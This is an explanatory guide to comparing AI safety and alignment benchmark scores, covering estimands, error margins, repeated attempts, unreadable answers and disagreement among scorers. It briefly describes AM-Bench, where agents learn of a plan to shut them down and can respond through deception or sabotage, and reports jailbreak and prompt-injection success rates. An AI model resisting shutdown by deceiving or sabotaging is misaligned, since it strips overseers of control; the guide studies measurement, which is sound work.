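# Comparing scores from different AI safety and alignment benchmarks

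## What a benchmark score is and when two scores can be compared

An AI safety benchmark is a standard test of how safely an AI model behaves. Its makers collect a fixed set of test cases, run a model on each, mark the answers by a set rule and combine the marks into a score such as "92% safe". Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and customers, journalists and officials use them to decide which of two models is safer. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, also expect benchmarks to matter a great deal in deciding which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" under the European Union's AI Act.

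Most of these scores are percentages, so they look comparable even when the tests have little in common. Benchmarks differ in the number of test cases, the situations those cases describe, and how strict the marking is. Comparing two scores therefore requires checking whether they measure the same thing, use the same scale, and differ by more than noise. Each check is needed, because two scores can differ by far more than chance would produce and still measure different things.

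### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark, or suite, consists of items, a scorer and a rule for combining scores. An item is one test case: a question, a harmful request, or a task for an agent (a model that works through several steps with tools such as email or a code editor). The scorer is everything that turns an answer into a score, including the judge (a person, a program or another language model) and the rubric, scale and threshold that the judge applies. The combining rule turns the item scores into one number, usually by averaging.

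A toy benchmark tests a model with four requests: for a phishing email, a poison recipe, a forged prescription and a way to read a partner's private messages. A language model acting as judge rates the harm in each answer from 1 to 5. Ratings of 3 or more count as unsafe, and the score is the share of safe answers. If the ratings are 1, 4, 2 and 1, three of the four answers are safe and the score is 75%. The same answers would score 50% if the benchmark's makers lowered the threshold to 2, because the prescription answer would then also count as unsafe. The answers would also score 50% if the makers kept the threshold at 3 but counted the poison request three times because it is the most dangerous, since the safe answers would then carry 3 of 6 units of weight.

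Scorers in real benchmarks vary at least this much. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) distinguishes three kinds. Rule-based scorers match text or compare the probabilities a model assigns to answers, judge-based scorers use a language model to grade free text, and trajectory-based scorers grade the transcript of a whole multi-turn exchange. Despite these differences, most safety benchmarks report a pass-or-fail proportion. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) rely mainly or solely on this measure. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

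### Safety benchmarks and alignment benchmarks

A typical safety benchmark tests whether a model complies with harmful requests from users, while an alignment benchmark tests whether it takes harmful actions that nobody asked for.

*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of the latter kind. Each scenario gives an agent two or three simple office tasks and a set of simulated tools. While reading its emails, the agent comes across a threat, such as the company's plan to shut it down, and a chance to counter it through deception, sabotage or similar means. No instruction directs the agent to either. There are 35 scenarios, one for each pairing of five kinds of threat with seven industries. Zhang and colleagues collected 25 responses per scenario, or 875 per model, and had a language model judge them. The ten models tested differed in misalignment by up to 62 points, with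 Claude Sonnet 4.6 near zero and two Gemini models at the top.

A model that refuses every harmful request could still do badly on AM-Bench, because AM-Bench contains no harmful requests. The scales also run in opposite directions, so 5% is a good result when the score measures misalignment and a very poor one when it measures refusal of harmful requests. Many authors call both kinds of test "safety benchmarks", so a benchmark's items are a better guide to what it measures than its title.

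Both kinds differ from a capability benchmark, which measures how well a model performs a task. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies, uses the term "propensity evaluation" for tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Ability can still be confused with propensity. As Yu and colleagues note, the old model GPT-2 cannot produce the weapon designs that GPT-5 might. GPT-2 would therefore pass an item about weapon design even if it had no restraint.

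### Estimates, estimands and the two-part condition

The toy benchmark's 75% describes the model's four answers exactly, but people usually want to know how often the model would behave safely with harmful requests of this sort. That frequency is the estimand, the quantity the score is meant to estimate, and the 75% is the estimate.

A single benchmark score can estimate more than one quantity. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact items in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar items. The uncertainty is larger for generalized accuracy because the benchmark's items are only a sample of that population. A difference between two models can therefore be reliable for the benchmark's own questions but not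 for similar questions in general.

The fullest account of what this means for safety scores comes from a group at Microsoft. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, study the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful goals for which a judge decides that the model complied. Their main example is jailbreaking, the use of tricks to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They define the estimand by three things: a true criterion *s* for what counts as a harmful response, a distribution *D* of harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works. In its simplest form the estimand for a system *L* is

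α = Pr[ s(L(x)) = 1 ], with the request x drawn from D.

In words, α is the probability that the system's response to such a request really is harmful. Nobody can observe it directly. A benchmark puts a finite list of n requests in place of *D* and a fallible judge *J* in place of *s*, and reports

attack success rate = (1/n) × Σ J(L(xᵢ)).

A "percent safe" score is one minus this rate.

From this, Chouldechova and colleagues derive two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The estimands must be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each score must be a valid measurement of its own estimand. They explain the first condition with a medical analogy. Suppose researchers compare two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the standard one. Even if both figures are accurate and the difference is statistically significant, the comparison is invalid at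 any sample size, because patients in one group had an extra year in which to die.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that one study in well-cited jailbreak research gave its own method 392 chances per request and the rival method only one, so the two scores estimated different quantities. Even when two scores estimate the same quantity, that quantity must also have a bearing on safety. A benchmark could define an unsafe response as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure that perfectly for every model, and its scores would be comparable but useless for judging safety.

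Measurement can also fail when the quantity being estimated is sensible. For a large 2024 comparison of jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to break AI companies' usage policies. They reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the political activities category. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's policy. They found that complying with one would clearly violate the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the requests asked only whether the model *could* do something. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence of how often the model violates the policy.

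The condition is hard to meet, and outsiders often cannot check whether it has been met. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define the attack success rate ambiguously and omit its computation from the accompanying code. They add that these faults are often impossible to correct afterwards without very detailed logs. Readers therefore often cannot verify a comparison of headline figures from two publications, though the comparison may still be correct.

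### Three kinds of comparison

The easiest comparison to defend is between two models on the same benchmark suite. The items and scale are the same, so the two scores normally estimate the same quantity, provided that both models ran under the same conditions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators always to use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders. It is more flexible about prompts and settings, because getting the best performance from each model may require different prompts. The evaluator still needs to check that the difference between the scores is larger than the noise.

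Two models' scores may not be comparable even if the same procedure produced them. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that if a developer has trained the newer model on the benchmark's items, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing in both models. The judge may also make more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's.

People compare one model's scores on two suites to see where it is strong and weak. This needs a common scale and items of matched difficulty, and both are often missing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, gives "hallucination rates" from two benchmarks of truthfulness. DeepSeek V3.2-Exp has a rate of 5.3% on the first, and the closely related DeepSeek V3.2 has a rate of 82% on the second. In the first, the model summarizes news articles that contain the correct information. In the second, it answers 6,000 questions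 in fields such as law and health, and has to supply the facts itself or admit that it does not know. The two rates therefore don't show that one version is fifteen times less truthful than the other, and Stanford HAI warns that the scales are not directly comparable.

The same problem arises when comparing categories within a single suite. A model may look more vulnerable on hate speech than on adult content only because the hate speech items are harder to handle. Chouldechova and colleagues describe one case where such a comparison makes sense, which is when the items in each category follow the distribution of real users' requests. The difference then shows which kind of harm occurs at a higher rate in actual use.

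Comparing two models scored on different suites requires all of this at once, because the model, the items and the scorer all change together. Published results often allow no better comparison. Stanford HAI tabulated the results of seven leading models on nine responsible-AI benchmarks and found that most were missing. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two benchmarks. The companies run internal safety tests but rarely disclose results on a common set of benchmarks. Independent testers fill part of the gap, but they use different scales. HELM Safety gives a mean score between 0 and 1, while AILuminate gives one of five grades from "Poor" to "Excellent".

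Scores from different benchmarks can in principle be compared. Using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of toxic speech in Canada, where an evaluator needs one definition of toxicity but different tests in English and French. Two suites with different items might likewise estimate the same quantity, but whoever compares their scores has to show that they do.

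### Labels that hide different quantities

You can't reliably infer what a metric measures from its name. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026 and recorded how each metric works and where it departs from the standard definition. The same few names recur across the catalogue with different definitions.

"Refusal rate" is among the most confusing metric names because its meaning depends on the benchmark. In SafetyPrompts it covers harmful requests, so a high rate is good, while the "over-refusal rate" in OR-Bench covers safe requests, so a high rate is bad. A model that refuses everything gets the best possible result on SafetyPrompts and the worst possible one on OR-Bench. T3 has a "wise refusal rate", which rewards a model for declining to answer when the evidence is uncertain.

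"Safety score" also means different things in different benchmarks. In NESSiE it means that the model did not leak information it had to withhold. In CASTLE it is an equally weighted average over aspects of safety for individual students, and in MedSafetyBench it is a weighted score for medical safety. "Accuracy" has the same formula across benchmarks, correct answers divided by all answers, but a correct answer is a true fact in SimpleQA, obedience to an explicit rule in RuLES and the right moderation label in GuardEval. The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged cases that should be flagged) with recall (the share of cases that should be flagged that are), as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Its meaning depends on what is being flagged, which is categories of content moderation in GuardEval and claims that a source document does not support in MiniCheck.

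The attack success rate has the same problem. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the "Top-1" rate means different things in two papers. In one, it is the share of requests on which at least one attack works, and in the other, it is the success rate of the single best attack over all requests. If there are two requests and two attacks, and each attack works on a different request, the rate is 100% under the first definition and 50% under the second.

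Solanke's examples show that labels clash among known benchmarks, but Solanke did not count how often this happens across the whole catalogue. Scores with different names can also come from the same set-up. NESSiE reports a safe score, a helpful score and a joint score, all from one keyword-matching set-up, so a model that does well on all three has not passed three independent tests.

### Two invented suites

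A made-up example combines these difficulties. Suite A is small and consists mostly of direct harmful requests like those in the toy benchmark. Suite B is ten times larger and consists mostly of agent tasks, in which a model uses tools and may cause harm during the task.

| | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 100 | 1,000 |
| Direct harmful requests | 80 (80%) | 400 (40%) |
| Agent tasks | 20 (20%) | 600 (60%) |
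| Reported result | Model 1: 90% safe | Model 2: 80% safe |

Model 1 scores ten points higher than model 2, but the two scores don't show whether model 1 is safer, model 2 is safer or the two are equally safe. The suites differ in scenario mix, meaning the share of items that belongs to each type of situation, and a model may handle one type much better than another. The reported results also leave out who judged the answers, how strict the threshold was and how many attempts each item allowed.

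## Checking how many items, attempts and valid answers lie behind a score

A score of "90% safe" could come from 90 safe answers out of 100 or from 9,000 out of 10,000. The test might have allowed one try at each item or a hundred, and the evaluators might have dropped every answer that the scorer couldn't read. These details affect how precise the score is and sometimes what it means. A reader with the counts can check most of these details with a calculator.

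### The margin of error on one score

The usual starting point is to treat a benchmark's items as a random sample from a large population of similar items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, builds a set of formulas for AI evaluations on this assumption. The simplest is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the observed score and the score the model would get on the whole population. If p is the observed share of safe answers and n is the number of items, then

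SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

A 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors on either side. Model 1 scored 90% on suite A's 100 items, so its standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 3 points and its margin is ±5.9 points. Model 2 scored 80% on suite B's 1,000 items, which gives a margin of ±2.5 points. Because n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many items. (More items make the score on one benchmark more precise, but they don't settle how many benchmarks a reliable combined score needs.)

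This formula is less reliable on small benchmarks. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of benchmarks for which they knew the model's true score. With 100 items, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when a model gets every item right or every item wrong, because p(1 − p) is then zero and the margin is ±0, however few items there were.

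Safety scores are often close to 0% or 100%, so this matters in practice. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives one case. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Anthropic reported that such attacks on browser agents running its model Opus 5 had a success rate of 0% across 129 test scenarios. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which runs between

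( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96.

When there are no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate simplifies to 3.84 / (n + 3.84). For 129 scenarios that is 2.9%, if each scenario counts as one independent trial. A perfect result on 20 items is compatible with a failure rate as high as 16%. The choice of formula matters less for a score like model 1's, where the Wilson interval is 82.6% to 94.5% and the ordinary formula gives 84.1% to 95.9%.

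### Items that resemble one another

Both formulas assume that every item adds independent information. This is false for many benchmarks because their makers write a few templates and produce variants of each, for instance by changing the company name in a phishing request. A model that handles one variant safely will probably handle the others safely too.

The standard correction is to divide the number of items by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per template and ρ is the correlation between results on items from the same template. The correlation is 0 if those results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The division gives the effective size, which is the number of independent items that would give the same precision.

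Suppose suite B's 1,000 items are 100 templates with ten variants each, and the correlation between results on variants of the same template (ρ) is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 1,000 items give about as much information as 182 independent ones. The margin of error on model 2's score grows from ±2.5 to ±5.8 points, almost as wide as the margin from suite A's 100 items.

The answer depends heavily on ρ, and real values vary a lot. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated it at about 0.74 for variants of the same school mathematics problem, but only about 0.04 for coding tasks from the same software repository. Applied to suite B, those values give very different results:

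| Within-template correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective size of 1,000 items | Margin on a score of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent items) | 1.0 | 1,000 | ±2.5 points |
| 0.04 (as in the coding tasks) | 1.4 | 735 | ±2.9 points |
| 0.5 (the example) | 5.5 | 182 | ±5.8 points |
| 0.74 (as in the mathematics variants) | 7.7 | 131 | ±6.9 points |
| 1 (identical results) | 10.0 | 100 | ±7.8 points |

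Neither of Qiu's datasets tests safety, so a safety benchmark built from templates could fall anywhere in this range.

Qiu also measured how much one model's score on 100 mathematics problems varied across repeated draws of problems. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. With ten templates, the ordinary 95% interval was about as wide as with 100, but it contained the target score only 51% of the time. The simple design effect somewhat underpredicted the increase in standard deviation, because the draws came from a limited pool of templates. A version of the formula that allowed for the size of the pool predicted a 3.49-fold increase, close to the measured 3.52.

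Anyone with the item-level results can calculate the correction without assuming a value for ρ. Miller's clustered standard error adds up the items' deviations from the average score within each cluster (a template or other shared source), then squares those totals and sums them. The square root of that sum, divided by n, is the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula. The questions therefore gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

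The clustered formula needs a reasonable number of clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals are also too narrow in small samples. Qiu tested a related method that resamples whole clusters. Its intervals never contained the target when all 40 coding tasks came from one repository, because a single source gives no information about how sources differ. Taking ρ from earlier results on similar items brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%. This is probably the best available correction for a benchmark with only a few templates.

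Repeated answers to the same item form clusters too. The 875 responses per model in AM-Bench, the test of office agents, come from only 35 scenarios. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 13, and the 875 responses would provide as much evidence about new scenarios as about 67 independent ones.

### Comparing two models on shared or different items

When two models answer the same items, much of the noise cancels out. An unusually hard set of items lowers both scores, so it has less effect on the difference between them. A paired comparison uses this by looking only at the items on which the models disagree. If b is the share of items on which only the first model is safe and c the share on which only the second is safe, the difference is b − c and its standard error is

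SE(paired) = √( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n ).

Suppose two models score 90% and 87% on the same 400 items. On 16 items (4%) only the first model is safe, and on 4 items (1%) only the second is. The paired standard error is 1.1 points, so the 3-point difference is 2.7 standard errors, above the usual threshold of 1.96. Because the models disagree on only 20 items, an exact test is a sensible check. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either model, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur about 1.2% of the time.

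Someone who knows only the two totals has to use the unpaired formula, √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which gives a standard error of 2.3 points. The same difference is then only 1.3 standard errors, so a real difference between the models would look like noise.

Models usually find the same items hard, so the unpaired margin is usually too wide. A difference that exceeds it is therefore fairly safe, but a difference that falls short may still be real. Miller recommends that developers publish the paired difference with its standard error, along with the correlation between the two models' item scores. The correlation alone is enough for a reader to work out the paired standard error from the two separate ones:

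SE(paired) = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation ).

Suites A and B share no items, so this fix isn't possible for them. Using the unpaired formula, the gap between model 1 and model 2 is 10 ± 6.4 points, or 10 ± 8.3 points after correcting for templates. The gap is larger than the noise in both cases, but the suites still differ in scenario mix and scorer.

Detecting a small difference between two models takes a large benchmark, even with pairing. In an example from Miller that uses plausible but invented values, an evaluator needs about 969 independent items to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

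### One attempt, many attempts and the best of K

Models often give different answers to the same item on different runs, and agents vary especially because an early difference can change everything they do afterwards. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, agent software and settings ten times each on the same 500 coding tasks. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Temperature controls the randomness of a model's answers, but setting it to zero did not remove the variation. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variation, because this changes the behaviour under test.

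Averaging several attempts per item is a better way to reduce this noise. Miller gives an example where the model's chance of success ranges evenly from 0 to 100% across items. There, a second attempt at each item cuts the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) by a third. Further attempts can bring the total cut to at most two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of items.

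Averaging leaves the estimand unchanged. Counting an item as failed if *any* attempt fails changes it. If each attempt has an independent chance p of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. A developer could therefore correctly report the same model as 99% safe, based on one attempt, or 37% safe, based on a hundred. The single-try rate describes a user who asks once, while the best-of-K rate, which counts a success if any of K attempts works, describes a persistent attacker.

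Chouldechova and colleagues show how misleading it can be to compare a success rate over many tries with a single-try rate. The jailbreak study that gave its own method 392 tries per request, and the rival only one, reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31 and concluded that its method was more effective. But a request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. If every request had the same chance, a single-try rate of about 0.6% would produce the 0.89. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the method and found a single-try rate of around 0.2 under most settings, below the 0.31 reported for the rival. A fairer test would have given both methods the same number of tries.

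They also tested how much repetition achieves without a jailbreak, by sending the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison of jailbreaks to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate of 31% for single tries on this model, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of a jailbreak's apparent strength may come from the number of tries.

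Using the formula to convert a published single-try rate into a best-of-K rate usually overstates the result. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for prompt injection attacks on that model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Putting p = 0.047 into the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The likely reason is that items differ, with some attacks working quickly and others almost never working however often the attacker repeats them.

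Two models with the same single-try failure rate can differ widely against an attacker who keeps trying. For example, one model might always fail on 10% of items and never on the rest, while another has a 10% chance of failing on each try at every item. Both have a single-try failure rate of 10%. With ten tries per item, the first model still fails on 10% of items, but the second fails at least once on about 65%.

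An exact conversion requires the item-level counts. If an evaluator made M attempts at an item and f of them failed, the chance that K attempts chosen at random from the M include at least one failure is

1 − C(M − f, K) / C(M, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With one failure in ten attempts, the result for K = 5 is 50%. Averaging over all items gives the best-of-5 rate, so a reader with the counts can bring two benchmarks to the same K, provided K is no larger than the number of attempts in either.

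It also matters whether a score counts success in at least one attempt or in every attempt. Bjarnason and colleagues report both for agents given five attempts at each task. One coding agent with a single-try rate of 34.4% solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% every time. On a safety benchmark, being safe at least once in five attempts would be a very weak standard, and the measure that normally matters is being safe in all five.

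Developers report attempts differently. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared what four companies published about prompt injection. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic gave results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark and for 1 and 200 attempts in coding and computer use. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google and Meta showed no results for repeated attempts. To compare these figures, a reader first has to find a number of attempts that they share.

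### Answers that the scorer could not read

A model may return nothing, break off halfway or answer in a format that the scorer doesn't recognise. Benchmarks differ in whether they count these cases as wrong or leave them out, and this choice can determine the score.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. On one task, models had to match descriptions of software vulnerabilities to the right type of weakness. Gemma-4 scored 100% under the benchmark's own rules, but the scoring program could read only two of its 1,000 answers, both correct, and ignored the rest. Counted over all 1,000 items, the score was 0.2%. Neither figure was a good measure of the model's ability, since Gemma-4 scored 70.9% when the researchers standardised the prompts and the method of extracting answers.

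Dropping unreadable answers affected many other results. On a task where models rated the severity of vulnerabilities, the released scoring program dropped such answers from nine of the ten models. Giving those answers the worst possible mark instead lowered the nine models' scores by a median of 55.9 points.

Invalid answers can also be counted as valid. In another benchmark, the audit found that the provider's system had rejected all 2,189 requests to GPT-5.4 because the benchmark set the limit on answer length too low. The scoring program treated the error messages as answers and found a few letters in them that happened to match the correct options, producing a score of 0.3%. With a higher limit, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%. The stored outputs revealed this problem, but a table that listed no missing answers would not have.

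On tests of knowledge and skill like these, an unreadable answer usually lowers the score or is excluded from it, but on a safety benchmark it may raise the score. A judge looking for harmful content would probably mark an empty reply as safe, so a model that often crashes could appear very cautious.

Readers who know the counts can put limits on the damage. If s of the n items have valid safe answers and u have invalid answers, then

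lowest possible score = s / n (every invalid answer counts as unsafe)

highest possible score = (s + u) / n (every invalid answer counts as safe).

Suppose that model 1's 90% on suite A came from 72 safe answers out of 80 valid ones, with 20 invalid. Its score over all 100 items then lies between 72% and 92%, depending on how many invalid answers are counted as safe. If model 2's 80% on suite B came from 792 safe answers out of 990 valid ones, with 10 invalid, its score over all items lies between 79.2% and 80.2%. Whether model 1 scores higher than model 2 therefore depends on how the evaluators treated model 1's 20 invalid answers. If the two ranges did not overlap, the order of the scores would be the same however the invalid answers were counted.

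The limits do not include sampling noise, so a cautious reader extends the range by the margin of error at each end. For model 1, this gives a range of roughly 63% to 97%. For Gemma-4, the limits would have been 0.2% and 100%, which shows that the test measured almost nothing.

### The order of the checks

It makes sense to start with the invalid answers, because the other calculations depend on them. The ordinary margin of error on Gemma-4's two correct answers out of two is ±0, so a reader who started with the standard error would have thought the result perfectly precise. The number of attempts comes next, because a single-try rate isn't comparable with a best-of-392 rate, whatever their margins of error. The last step is to check whether the difference between the scores exceeds the noise.

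| Order | Check | What a failure looks like in a published table | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Valid answers | Percentages with no count of invalid answers; one model at exactly 100% or near 0% while similar models score in between | Calculate the lowest and highest possible scores |
| 2 | Attempts per item | An "attack success rate" with no number of attempts; a new method with many tries beside rivals with one | Compare only at the same number of attempts |
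| 3 | Independent items | A large item count with no number of templates or scenarios; repeated responses counted as items | Divide the count by the design effect |
| 4 | Margin of error | Scores to one decimal place from a few dozen items; ±0 beside a score of 0% or 100% | Use the Wilson interval on small benchmarks or near the extremes |
| 5 | Shared items | A margin for each model but none for the difference; models tested on different subsets | Use the paired formula if item-level results exist, and otherwise the unpaired one |

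## Allowing for different scoring rules

Two benchmarks' scores can be on different scales even when each is based on plenty of valid, independent answers, because one benchmark's scorer may accept answers that the other's would mark as unsafe. From the percentages alone, a reader can't tell whether the scores differ because one model is safer or because one scorer is more lenient. Researchers can separate these effects by scoring the same answers with each scorer.

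### Five scorers applied to the same answers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, did this with five popular benchmarks. All five test whether a model complies with harmful requests and take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies, so users might expect the scores to agree. The researchers collected one answer to each prompt from each of 13 open models, then had all five benchmarks' scorers mark every answer. This produced 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer, only five of which match a benchmark as published. Because all the scorers marked the same answers, differences between scorers can't come from chance variation in the answers.

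The scorers define an unsafe answer differently:

| Benchmark | What its scorer looks for | Average unsafe score on its own prompts | Unsafe rate on ForbiddenQuestions prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 0.201 | 0.12 |
| StrongREJECT | An answer that is specific and convincing and not a refusal | 0.211 | 0.45 |
| HEx-PHI | Degree of compliance that violates policy, rated 1 to 5 | 2.508 out of 5 | 0.29 |
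| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 0.568 | 0.35 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | Some level of answer to the question | 0.974 | 0.974 |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer marks the models' answers unsafe almost every time. The other four scorers give the same answers an unsafe rate of only 0.12 to 0.45, so the high figure comes mainly from the scorer. The published versions of JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT give nearly equal scores (0.201 and 0.211), but when their scorers are applied to identical answers, one gives an unsafe rate almost four times the other's. Similar headline scores are therefore poor evidence that two benchmarks share a scale.

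Khan and Hadfield-Menell also measured how much each model's unsafe rate varied when they changed only the scorer or only the prompts. The median standard deviation was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompts. The scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and a one-sided test gave p = 0.05, so they describe the result as suggestive. The study's evidence that scorers matter a lot is much stronger than its evidence that they matter more than prompts.

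Scorers disagree more about some prompts than others. Unsafe rates varied most between scorers on HarmEval, which uses prompts selected for toxic wording. The standard deviation was 0.197, compared with about 0.11 for StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, which use requests with specific answers. Many of the most disputed prompts asked for an explanation of something harmful, such as how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. Some scorers penalised any substantial explanation, while others penalised only usable instructions.

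The choice of benchmark had the least effect on the highest- and lowest-ranked models. Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models, and two models whose makers had removed their tendency to refuse stayed among the four least safe. The models in the middle moved much more. A model adapted for finance spanned nine positions, and two other specialised models spanned six. (These rankings leave out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which barely separates the models.) The shifts in the middle are a problem for anyone choosing between models, because people usually need a benchmark when the models are close.

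A different scale is only one possible reason for disagreement. The benchmarks may also measure different things under the same label. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested this with a method that the psychologists Campbell and Fiske introduced in 1959. If "privacy" is a real common category, two benchmarks' privacy scores should rank models more alike than one benchmark's scores for privacy and for other harms do. The table gives the average rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

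| Harm category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
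| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only the first four of the ten categories pass the test. The exact count means little, because four categories pass and three fail by less than 0.03, and with 13 models such small differences could easily be chance. The gaps of 0.33 to 0.40 for hate, political campaigning and privacy are less likely to be chance. Rescaling cannot make two privacy scores comparable if different models do well on each benchmark.

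All 13 models were open, and the four standard ones were small (7 to 9 billion parameters), so the figures may not apply to leading commercial models. The study also tests each scorer as a whole, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from the judge model, the rubric or the threshold.

### The judge's instructions and the judge model

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, varied only the wording of the judge's instructions. Zhang collected six models' answers to the 400 requests in HarmBench and had one judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark them under 12 versions of the instructions. All 12 used the same definition of harm, but DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Even among versions that differed only in phrasing, not in structure or the role they gave the judge, the rate moved by up to 20.1 percentage points.

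The effect varied widely across models and categories of harm. GPT-4.1's rate changed by only 2.1 points. The rate for copyright requests changed by 39.6 points, and no other category's changed by more than 5.4. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they probably account for most of the overall effect, and scores on a benchmark without such contested items might change much less. As in the crossed study, the highest- and lowest-ranked models kept their ranks, while those in the middle swapped. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which wording is right.

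Changing the judge model can have very little effect if everything else stays the same. *EmbodiSafety*, a benchmark of how well models understand physical risks, scores answers against reference answers and fixed criteria. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) reports that replacing GPT-5 as judge with Claude Sonnet 5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash changed each of five models' scores by at most 1.5 points. Only models with scores within 1.9 points of one another changed places in the ranking.

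Without such fixed criteria, changing the judge can reverse a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak whose success rate under a rule-based judge was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. Detailed criteria and reference answers probably explain much of *EmbodiSafety*'s stability, though no experiment here tests that directly.

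### How judge errors change a score

Judges also make mistakes, and a short formula gives their effect. Let α be the true share of unsafe answers. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe answers that it correctly flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Flagged answers come from both groups, so on average

observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

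Suppose a model's true unsafe rate is 10%. A lenient judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.02 would measure 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 10.8%. A strict judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.15 would measure 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 23%. The strict judge catches more of the unsafe answers, but its estimate is much further from the true rate because it also flags many safe ones.

False positives matter most when models are fairly safe. If the true rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the lenient judge's figure falls only from 2.9% to 2.1% and the strict judge's from 15.8% to 15.1%. At a true rate of 0.1%, nearly everything either judge flags is a false positive.

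Solving the formula for α gives the correction:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

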